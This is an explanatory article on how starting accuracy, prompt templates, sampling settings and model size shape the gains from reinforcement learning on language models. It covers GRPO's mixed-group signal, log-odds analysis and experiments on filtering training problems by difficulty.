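# How starting accuracy, reasoning prompts and model size shape what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

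## Starting success rate, gain, and the claim that links them

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better attempts more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Because the model learns from its own attempts rather than from worked solutions, its ability before this stage affects what RL can add. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is and even about its direction.

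In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. This training sets the model's numerical weights, or parameters (a "7B" model has seven billion), which assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To get an answer, one supplies a prompt and samples from the model, drawing tokens one at a time according to these probabilities. Because sampling involves chance, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next. The temperature controls the amount of randomness. At 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it draws from the unadjusted probabilities. A token limit cuts off responses that exceed a set length.

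The base model is the model before a given RL run. Usually it has had only pre-training. Some developers first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example solutions, so what they call the "base" model is rather different.

Most of the evidence concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of this training as maximizing the expected reward over the training problems. With a 0/1 reward, this is the share of correct responses.

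### One step of GRPO

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its R1 models, gives the settings for R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT. At each step, the system sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at temperature 1, and a program scored all 512 responses.

GRPO then converts each response's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses to a question are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers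 the probability of those in the wrong ones, within limits on how far one step can go. The next step samples new responses from the updated model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this advantage compares a response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Under a 0/1 reward, GRPO therefore learns only from mixed groups, those with at least one success and one failure. How often mixed groups occur depends on the model's success rate.

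### Pass@1 and pass@k

The starting success rate, p, is the probability, before RL, that one sampled response to a problem is correct. Its average over a set of problems is pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, again averaged over problems. For a single problem and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 0.01, a single response fails with probability 0.99, but 256 responses all fail with probability 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so pass@256 is about 0.92. At p = 0.001, pass@256 is still about 0.23.

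The same average starting accuracy can give RL a training signal on nearly every problem or on none. Suppose a model has p = 0.5 on every problem in one test, but in another it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 50% on both tests, while pass@256 is practically 100% on the first and 50% on the second. With GRPO groups of 16, nearly every group on the first test would contain both correct and incorrect answers, and no group on the second would.

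The two measures also define sharpening, in which RL raises the frequency of answers the base model already produces without enlarging the set of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reproduced sharpening only when SFT preceded RL. Applying RL directly to a 1B model at various points in its pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because 32 samples can miss solvable problems that several hundred would reveal.

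### What a starting rate belongs to

A value of p describes a model under a stated prompt, sampling setting and token limit. Changing any of these can change p even if the model's weights stay the same.

Prompts can drastically change a model's starting accuracy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on the MATH500 set of competition problems. The model solved 69.0% when given only the question, 50.6% with a template asking it to reason step by step, and 0.0% with the R1-Zero template, which describes an assistant that thinks and then answers, each in a marked section. Both templates are reasoning prompts, which make a model write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer. A direct answer, by contrast, gives the result with no written steps. Reasoning prompts often help, but here they lowered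 accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's pre-training text already contained questions joined to their answers, so that adding any template disrupted its answering.

Sampling settings matter less, but they can still change scores by more than many reported improvements. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on three mathematics sets. Pass@1 varied by up to 15% with temperature alone and by up to 8% with top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. One of the sets, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least ten runs.

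The token limit works differently, since an unfinished response scores zero however good it is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, which had all already been fine-tuned to write long reasoning. It selected problems on which the RL models finished more often and scored higher at a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the starting models scored 0.44 at that limit and 0.80 at 64,000 tokens, which is above the RL models' 0.68. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from finishing within the limit.

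All of this also affects gain, which is the success rate after RL minus the rate before it. Ideally both measurements use the same conditions, but that is not always practical. Bansal and colleagues gave their base models eight worked examples in the prompt and their RL-trained models none, because the base models could not reliably follow a question-and-answer format without the examples.

### Three claims under one name

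The idea that RL works better from a good start covers three separate claims:

- The no-success claim: if the model never produces a correct response, RL has nothing to learn from.
- The higher-finish claim: models with a higher success rate before RL also have a higher one afterwards.
- The larger-gain claim: models with a higher success rate before RL improve by more.

The no-success claim, that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, is the oldest and the safest. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. They found that improvement stalls because problems the model fails contribute no training signal, so they supplied the correct answer as a hint and let the model reason towards it. Liu and colleagues made the same point about RL: a model that cannot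 sample one correct solution gets no reward and so cannot improve. Practitioners have seen this too, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which every attempt at an overly hard task failed and the gradient stayed at zero throughout.

The claim needs careful wording, because a starting success rate of zero on one problem does not in itself prevent gains on it, provided that related problems yield successes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model must switch to another. In one run, the model never tried the switch on one of nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because successes on the other rules had taught it a shared skill.

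Bansal and colleagues directly support the claim that a model with a higher starting success rate also finishes higher. Across their pre-training checkpoints, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k after it, on both grade-school and competition mathematics. The claim holds less well when the starting rates come from different prompts to the same model. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under three prompts that gave it average starting scores of roughly 8%, 24% and 33%. With suitable training questions, all three runs ended near 40%.

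### Why a higher finish does not mean a larger gain

Suppose RL raises one model's success rate from 20% to 50% and another's from 60% to 75%. The second model starts and finishes higher, but it gains 15 points while the first gains 30.

If the finishing rate is a straight-line function of the starting rate with slope b, the higher-finish claim is true if b is above 0. The gain is the finish minus the start, so its slope is b − 1, and the larger-gain claim is true if b is above 1. In the example b is 25/40, or 0.625. A chart of scores after RL against scores before it can therefore slope upward even though the gains shrink as the starting score rises.

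Gains shrink partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points. For this reason some comparisons use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where equal increases multiply the odds by the same factor. Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four (from 1:4 to 1:1), a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. Going from 60% to 75% doubles them (from 3:2 to 3:1), a gain of 0.69. The model that starts lower gains more on both scales here, but the two scales can rank gains differently. A rise from 1% to 5% is 4 points and 1.65 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% is 10 points and only 0.41. A claim that one gain is larger than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Points measure the additional correct answers, whereas log-odds come closer to measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

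Some measured cases, in order of starting rate:

| Run | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, 1B model early in pre-training, grade-school mathematics | about 2% | about 18% | 16 | 2.4 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero, AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 62.3 | 2.9 |
| Coding agent without SFT | 31.9% | 35.9% | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Same coding agent after SFT | 35.2% | 43.0% | 7.8 | 0.33 |

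Only the last two rows can be compared fairly, because the others differ too much in task, model and training budget. These two rows come from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same RL objective to one agent before and after SFT, and they favour the larger-gain claim on either scale. The test had 270 software issues, so the gains amount to about 11 and 21 additional repairs. But SFT had also taught the agent to spread its attempts over more places in the code, which may have helped RL more than the 3.3 points of extra starting accuracy did.

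Other comparisons go against the claim. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT captured 75% to 78% of the improvement available to the base model, and RL after SFT changed almost nothing. RL applied directly to the base model, which had far more room to improve, added only 1.6 and 3.0 points on the two test sets. Bansal and colleagues found that a 4B model started and finished above a 1B model without gaining more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests a reason why gains don't consistently rise or fall with starting accuracy. In its controlled tasks, RL produced real gains only where the model had room left to improve and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

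### DeepSeek's remark on small base models

*DeepSeek-R1* is an early source for the claim that the base model determines what RL can do. It reports that the team first tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The team then moved to models of 32B, 230B and 671B parameters and saw substantial gains.

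DeepSeek attributed this to model capacity. As their responses grew longer, the small models fell into repetition and could not make use of long reasoning, and the team concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on capacity. The result does not clearly support the larger-gain claim, because DeepSeek gave no starting scores with it. Larger models usually start higher as well, so we can't separate the effect of a low starting rate from that of a small model.

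A size of 7B is not a firm lower limit either. The same report describes RL on another 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates. The instruction-tuned version, without this RL run, scored 7.9%.

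## How the starting success rate sets the size of the training signal

DeepSeek's small-model runs don't show whether a low starting success rate held those models back, but we can calculate how the success rate on a single problem affects training. It determines how often the problem produces an update and how much that update changes the model.

### The chance of a mixed group

With G independent responses to a problem, the chance that all are correct is p^G and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, the only kind from which GRPO learns, is what remains:

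1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem the model nearly always solves adds as little to training as one it nearly always fails. If p were 10% on every question in one of R1-Zero's training steps, about 26 of the 32 groups of 16 answers would produce an update, compared with about 5 if p were 1%.

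When p is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size roughly doubles that chance, but it also doubles the number of responses the system has to generate. Eight groups of 8 contain on average as many correct responses as one group of 64. When success is very rare, a run can go many steps without a correct response.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the rule. It sampled 512 responses to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and selected 190 problems on which the responses were either all right or all wrong. When GRPO trained on only these problems, the advantages vanished, and the model was updated only by a penalty that keeps it near its starting point.

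In the formula, p is the model's current success rate, so the starting rate determines the share of mixed groups only at the first step. The share changes as the model improves.

### How much each response counts

Within a mixed group, the success rate also sets the weight of each response. With a 0/1 reward, the average reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's formula gives an advantage of

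- +√((1 − p)/p) for a correct response, and
- −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes how the weight of each success or failure depends on the success rate, p. At p = 0.1, a success counts +3 and a failure −0.33, so training strongly reinforces each of the few successes and lightly penalizes each failure. At p = 0.9, a success counts +0.33 and a failure −3, so training heavily penalizes the rare failures.

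GRPO calculates the weight on a success from the success rate within the group. In a group of G responses with both successes and failures, that rate is at least 1/G, which limits the weight. A lone success among eight responses has a weight of √7, or about 2.65, whether the model's true success rate p is 5% or 0.1%. If GRPO used p instead, the weight would grow without limit as p fell, reaching 9.9 at 1% and 31.6 at 0.1%.

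A high weight per success does not make hard problems more influential overall, because they have few successes. Multiplying the share of successes, p, by the weight of each, √((1 − p)/p), gives a total weight of √(p(1 − p)). Failures have the same total weight in the opposite direction. For large groups, this total is 0.5 at p = 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. For groups of 8, the average is about 0.46, 0.21 and 0.026, counting groups that all succeed or all fail as zero, so a problem at 1% gets about one eighteenth of the total weight of a problem at 50%.

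With large groups, the average GRPO update for a problem is √(p(1 − p)) times the gradient of the log-odds of success. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-odds fastest. Its length varies between problems, which is one reason problems with equal p can respond differently to training.

Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation because it biases training by difficulty (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026, *Noise-corrected GRPO*). Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the average but skips the division, so the multiplier becomes p(1 − p). For large groups, a problem with a 1% success rate then gets 4% of the multiplier of a problem at 50%, compared with 20% under standard GRPO. Standard GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems than Dr. GRPO does, although both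 give the most weight to problems near 50%.

### The log-odds shift

The size of one update does not reveal where training ends. A simple answer exists for an idealized version of RL that includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes responses from the trained model, compares the probability that the trained model and the base model assign to each, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Training then maximizes

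average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β is the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model close to its start.

Consider one problem with starting rate p, and call the rate after training q. All correct responses earn the same reward, so there is no reason to change their probabilities relative to one another, and the same goes for the wrong ones. The only choice is how much total probability to move from wrong responses to correct ones. The objective becomes

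q − β × [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

The log-odds after training equal the log-odds before it plus 1/β. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, start from an equivalent statement: the best trained model multiplies the probability of each response by e raised to the reward divided by β, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Every problem gets the same shift in log-odds, but the same shift is worth very different amounts in percentage points:

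| Before | After a shift of 2 | Gain in points | After a shift of 4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 | 5.2% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 35.5% | 34.5 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 | 85.8% | 75.8 |
| 27% | 73.2% | 46.2 | 95.3% | 68.3 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 98.2% | 48.2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 99.8% | 9.8 |

A shift of 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5, multiplies the odds by about 7.4. It adds few points for a problem that starts at 1%, because the rate is still low after its odds rise sevenfold, or for one that starts at 90%, which has only 10 points left to gain. The gain in points is largest when the rate starts as far below 50% as it ends above it. This means starting at 27% for a shift of 2 and at 12% for a shift of 4. As the shift grows during a run, the problems that have gained the most are therefore ones with lower starting rates. The larger-gain claim from the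 previous section holds only for starting rates below this peak.

The formula is less useful for predicting where a real run ends, because developers set β very low. Mroueh's experiment set β to 0.1, which implies a shift of 10 and would take a problem from 1% to 99.6%. The MATH experiments used 0.001. Other developers drop the penalty, which makes the ideal solution 100% on every problem with any chance of success. Real runs stop long before reaching this ideal, so the shift is better read as a measure of how far a run has progressed.

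Bae and colleagues use the same solution to argue that problems at p = 0.5 are the best to train on. They measure how much a problem can teach by the KL divergence between the starting model and the ideal one, which they say is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This formula peaks at p = 0.5, but it is an approximation for small shifts, not a true lower bound. At p = 0.5 and a shift of 2, it gives 0.50, while the actual divergence is 0.43. With that shift, the actual divergence peaks at a starting success rate of about 34%. This still supports avoiding problems with very low or very high success rates, but it weakens the case for choosing those at exactly 50%.

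### Mroueh's recursion for GRPO

GRPO does not use the raw reward, so its shift is not simply 1/β. The gap between the advantage of a success and that of a failure is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which changes as the success rate changes. Mroueh therefore treats training as a series of rounds. Each round takes the advantages from the previous round's success rate and finds the model that maximizes the objective with those advantages fixed. In log-odds, the success rate after round n is

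log-odds(pₙ) = log-odds(p₀) + 1 / (β √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)),

where p₀ is the starting rate and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The shift always counts from the starting model, because the KL penalty does.

If a problem starts at a 10% success rate, with β = 1 and a negligible ε, the first round adds 1/0.3, or 3.33, to the starting log-odds, which raises the rate to 76%. At 76%, the formula adds only 2.33 to the same starting log-odds, so the second round lowers the rate to 53%. The third round gives 45%, and the rate stays there because 45% is a fixed point, a rate that the formula returns unchanged. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the starting rate, provided that the starting rate is neither 0 nor 1. This is because the term added to the starting log-odds is always positive.

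The proof does not guarantee that training reaches a fixed point. There can be several, and the success rate is certain to settle at one only if it starts close enough to that point and the curve is not too steep there. With β = 5 and a start of 0.1%, the calculated rate jumps back and forth instead of settling. The derivation also assumes that each round finds the exact optimum among all possible models, as if every problem had its own adjustable probabilities. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on weights shared across problems. Mroueh shows that the success rate still ends close to the fixed point if the resulting errors add up to a small total.

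Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small, already fine-tuned model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Average success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions climbed quickly towards 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly moved. With β = 0.1, however, the recursion adds about 20 or more to the log-odds of success, enough to take even a question at 0.1% to practically 100%. The measured rates approached the predicted fixed points but stopped short, so the experiment supports the direction of the prediction better than its size. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors.

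El Mansouri and colleagues extend the recursion to checkers that make mistakes. Errors weaken the shift and lower the fixed point, but it stays above the starting rate as long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates sum to less than one. In the example above, a checker that wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones would lower the fixed point from 45% to 36%.

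Mroueh's recursion also leaves out clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) estimates the effect of clipping early in training. With the usual limit of 20%, an update stops raising a correct response's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value. So p rises by a factor of about 1.2, from 1% to 1.2% or from 50% to 60%. In log-odds these are steps of 0.18 and 0.41, so clipping slows progress on hard problems more than the uniform shift would suggest.

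Even that estimate overstated how much unusual solutions gain from training. He et al. trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and ranked the correct proofs for each problem by their probability before training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely ones. They attribute this to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, because the GRPO objective itself does not favour likely proofs.

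### Filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard

The formulas describe how much training on a problem improves the model's performance on that same problem, but developers want higher accuracy on new problems. Several teams have chosen training problems by success rate to test whether those with a stronger signal also lead to larger gains on new problems.

The simplest method is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system built by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling problems until the batch is full. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 responses per problem and added its improvements one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of them. Without the filter, the share of all-correct groups kept growing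 during training, so each batch contained fewer useful problems and its gradient became noisier. Discarding groups means generating more responses, but the run took no longer because it needed fewer training steps.

This result supports the rule about mixed groups but not a preference for problems of medium difficulty, because dynamic sampling treats a problem with 1 success in 16 attempts the same as one with 8. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter and then gives hard problems extra weight.

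Bae and colleagues tested stricter filters. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 7B parameters, after SFT on worked solutions, and kept only problems whose current success rate over 16 responses fell within a given band. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Problems kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.2 | 37.3 |
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3 | 39.9 |
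| Success rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 |

Dropping groups that were all successes or all failures added a point or less. Most of the benefit came from also dropping groups with only a few successes or only a few failures, as the variance argument predicts. Scores on one benchmark, a small AIME set, fluctuated between 0% and 13%, but without it the 3B model's averages are still 32.1 for all problems and 35.9 for the 0.3–0.7 band.

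With a narrower band, from 0.4 to 0.6, the 3B model scored 29.9. Training with this band overtook unfiltered GRPO in less than half the updates, but filling each batch took many more responses. With 16 samples, a problem whose true success rate is exactly 50% has a measured rate inside the band only about 55% of the time, so the filter rejects many suitable problems.

Filters that removed only the hardest or only the easiest problems did worse than no filter, with average scores between 23.8 and 25.9. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the score to 24.9, even though such groups contribute nothing under a pure 0/1 reward. One possible explanation is that the runs also rewarded format and language, so an all-wrong group could still produce an update. Part of the difference may also be chance.

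Bae and colleagues compared filtering problems once, before training, with filtering them at every step. When they kept only problems that the starting model solved at a rate of 0.2 to 0.8, the 3B model scored 26.3, the same as with no filter. When they applied the same band to the model's current success rate at every step, it scored 29.8. The starting rate soon goes out of date because problems that were middling at the start become easy and some hard ones become middling.

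### Where harder problems won

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ranked training problems by the starting model's success rate and trained on the easiest 10%, the 10% around the median, the hardest 10% or a random 10%. Each run used the same number of problems, responses and updates. On GSM8K, three instruction-tuned models gained 34 to 39 points from training on the hardest problems, 24 to 29 from the median problems and 3 to 15 from the easiest.

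Mixed groups explain much of this. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of groups over the whole run were mixed on the hardest problems, compared with 25% on the median problems and 4% on the easiest. Across all models and selections, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. The hardest problems were the hardest tenth of a particular problem set, and the models could evidently solve many of them some of the time. As training went on, groups on the easier problems became all correct, while the hardest problems kept producing mixed groups. This fits the log-odds table, in which a longer run favours a lower starting success rate.

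The advantage of training on the hardest problems nearly disappeared with a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B started much lower on GSM8K, and it gained 40.3 points from the hardest problems, 39.4 from the median ones and 36.5 from the easiest. Even the easiest set produced mixed groups 21% of the time. How useful a problem is for training therefore depends on the model as well as the problem. Pikus and colleagues also report that the hardest set was the only one that improved results on AIME 2025, a harder test, but the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one question out of 15.

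*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a stricter definition of hard problems and found that they were the worst choice for training. It counted a MATH problem as hard only if the starting model failed all eight attempts. Across three models, training on these problems alone gave average scores 1.1 to 11.2 points lower than training on the full set, while training on problems the model had solved at least once gave scores 0.5 to 1.0 points higher. Part of the drop came from lucky guesses, because a correct answer without valid reasoning earns the same reward as a sound solution.

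A problem can have a low success rate because the token limit is too short for its answer. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained Qwen3-4B on small sets of either easy problems or a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. In a counting task, 100 mixed problems raised test accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%, and it took 500 easy problems to match that. In a task about graphs (networks of points joined by lines), easy problems worked better than mixed ones at every training-set size. The larger graphs needed long answers, but the limit was 2,048 tokens, and around 70% of the responses on the mixed sets contained no answer that the checker could read. Because the harder problems needed more tokens than the limit allowed, their low success rate didn't reliably show what the model could learn from them.

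These results have two weaknesses as a test of the starting success rate. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other models solved it, not by how often the model they were training solved it.

### Easy, Mixed and Curated problems

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, repeated the counting experiment and fixed both of its weaknesses. He drew eight responses to each problem from Qwen3-4B-Base, the model he was about to train, and called a problem easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. The Easy set had 100 easy problems. The Mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems. The Curated set kept the 73 problems from the Mixed set with between one and seven correct responses, which would have given GRPO a group with both correct and incorrect responses.

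GRPO trained on each set for 300 steps, in three runs with different random seeds. For comparison, Chaudhry also applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which collects the base model's own correct responses and fine-tunes on them. The test had 300 new problems, a third from each level:

| Training set | GRPO | GRPO, hard third of the test | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 29.0% | 67.3% |
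| Easy | 74.3% | 40.7% | 65.9% |
| Mixed | 78.8% | 58.0% | 69.6% |
| Curated | 77.8% | 52.7% | 66.9% |

Selecting problems with mixed outcomes did not measurably improve GRPO. The Curated set scored 1.0 point below the Mixed set (uncertainty range −3.7 to +1.7). This is expected from the mixed-group formula, because GRPO already ignores groups without a mixed outcome. Of the 100 Mixed problems, 27 had given eight identical outcomes before training. The share of groups that contributed no gradient rose from 26% to 29% in the first 25 steps to 61% to 70% in the last 25. Selecting problems at the start could not prevent this rise, whereas dynamic sampling would have replaced those groups with ones that did contribute.

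Models trained on the Mixed set scored 4.4 points higher than models trained on the Easy set, but this difference was below the threshold Chaudhry had set before training, and the three Easy runs themselves ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. On a separate set of longer problems, the Easy models scored higher, but the token limit cut off so many responses that Chaudhry drew no conclusion. The benefit of varied difficulty that Bauer and colleagues reported for RL therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed.

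Most of the improvement came on hard problems, which account for 85% of the Mixed set's gain. The base model already solved 92% of the easy test problems, so there was little room for improvement. We would expect a pattern like this from the log-odds table once a run has changed the model enough. The gains were also a case of sharpening, since the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

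The comparison with rejection sampling tests whether GRPO's advantage lies only in which problems it learns from. GRPO stayed 8 to 11 points ahead on all three sets. Chaudhry had predicted that using the Curated set would let rejection sampling close most of the gap, but it closed none of it. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning for three rounds, each time with responses from the newly trained model, closed about 30% of the gap.

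The way each method weights problems may explain some of the remaining gap. Rejection sampling keeps every correct response, so a problem's share of the training data is proportional to its success rate. Only 595 of the 7,961 responses kept from the Mixed set came from hard problems. GRPO gives no weight to problems the model always solves and raises the weight of rare successes. Chaudhry did not test rejection sampling with the same number of responses for each problem, which might have narrowed the gap. All of his results come from one task and one model, and he trained only a small set of added parameters.

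## What happens when correct answers are rare

Chaudhry's base model could already solve almost every problem within 64 attempts, but on harder tasks a model may produce only one correct answer in thousands of attempts. Such a low starting rate could prevent RL from succeeding however long it trains, delay success until the training budget is large enough, or leave success to chance, so that some runs succeed while identical ones fail. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this with more than 1,500 RL runs. In their experiments, a low rate both delayed success and made it depend on chance.

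### A game with a rare correct move

The researchers wrote their own text game and trained their own models on it so that they could measure very low success rates exactly. In the game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and two tools lie next to it. Normally the default tool, here a key, works 80% of the time, and the other tool, a hammer, never works. In 5% of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always works. Every failure produces the same message, so a player cannot tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or because the rule has changed.

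The probability that the rule has changed rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%. A good player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

Each model learned from 9 million games played by two scripted players. One switched tools with the probabilities above. The other kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which is too late to win under the time limits that RL later imposed. The researchers varied the mix of players so that, after two failures, the timely switch made up as many as 1 in 23 decisions or as few as 1 in 23,000. The models learned to switch about as often as the players in their training games did.

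During RL, a model received a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, and a standard run had 102,400 attempts. RL worked well when all the games came from the player who switched in time. It raised the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures from 56% to 77%, and lowered it from 22% to 10% after a single failure, when the key is still the better choice.

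### Nine rules or none

The game had nine test rules, each with its own obstacle and default tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count a run as having "taken off" if, on more than half of the rules, it makes the model more likely to switch. Of the 210 runs with rarer switches and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts, 138 learned the switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on one to eight.

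Fewer runs took off as the switch became rarer. When the training games contained it in 1 of 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs took off. At about 1 in 115, 10 of 30 did, and at 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did. Those 90 runs left the models slightly worse. The key still won most games, so RL kept reinforcing it, and the already small probability of switching fell by a quarter to a half.

Near the boundary, the outcome looked random. The same base model could improve rapidly with one group size and fail to with another. The models that improved rapidly had learned the general skill of switching tools after the default fails. The researchers suspect that a success on any rule strengthens one mechanism common to all the rules, but they have not looked inside the models to check.

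### Counting successful groups

One number, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would take off. Let qᵢ be the chance that a single attempt at problem i switches in time and wins. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups:

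D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N].

D is smaller than the number of mixed groups because an attempt can also win with the key, and the model learns nothing about the hammer from those wins.

About half of all runs took off when D was 35. With D at 10, one in ten took off, and with D at 80, nine in ten. The curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted to 400 runs is approximately

chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−0.0032 × D^1.5).

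If each successful group had its own fixed chance of triggering the change, the exponent would be 1. The higher exponent suggests that successes build on one another, so that 40 successful groups have more than twice the effect of 20.

If each response has a 0.001 chance of being correct, a group of 16 has a 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, chance of containing at least one correct response. Getting 35 such groups would take about 2,200 groups on average, or 35,000 responses. At 32 questions per step, R1-Zero would process that many groups in 69 steps. If the chance of a correct response were 0.0001, it would need about ten times as many steps. By this measure, a success rate that looks hopeless in a small test can be high enough for an ordinary training run.

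The same formula gives the number of responses needed for other group sizes:

| Group size | Responses needed at a 1% success chance | Responses needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,550 | 35,100 |
| 16 | 3,770 | 35,300 |
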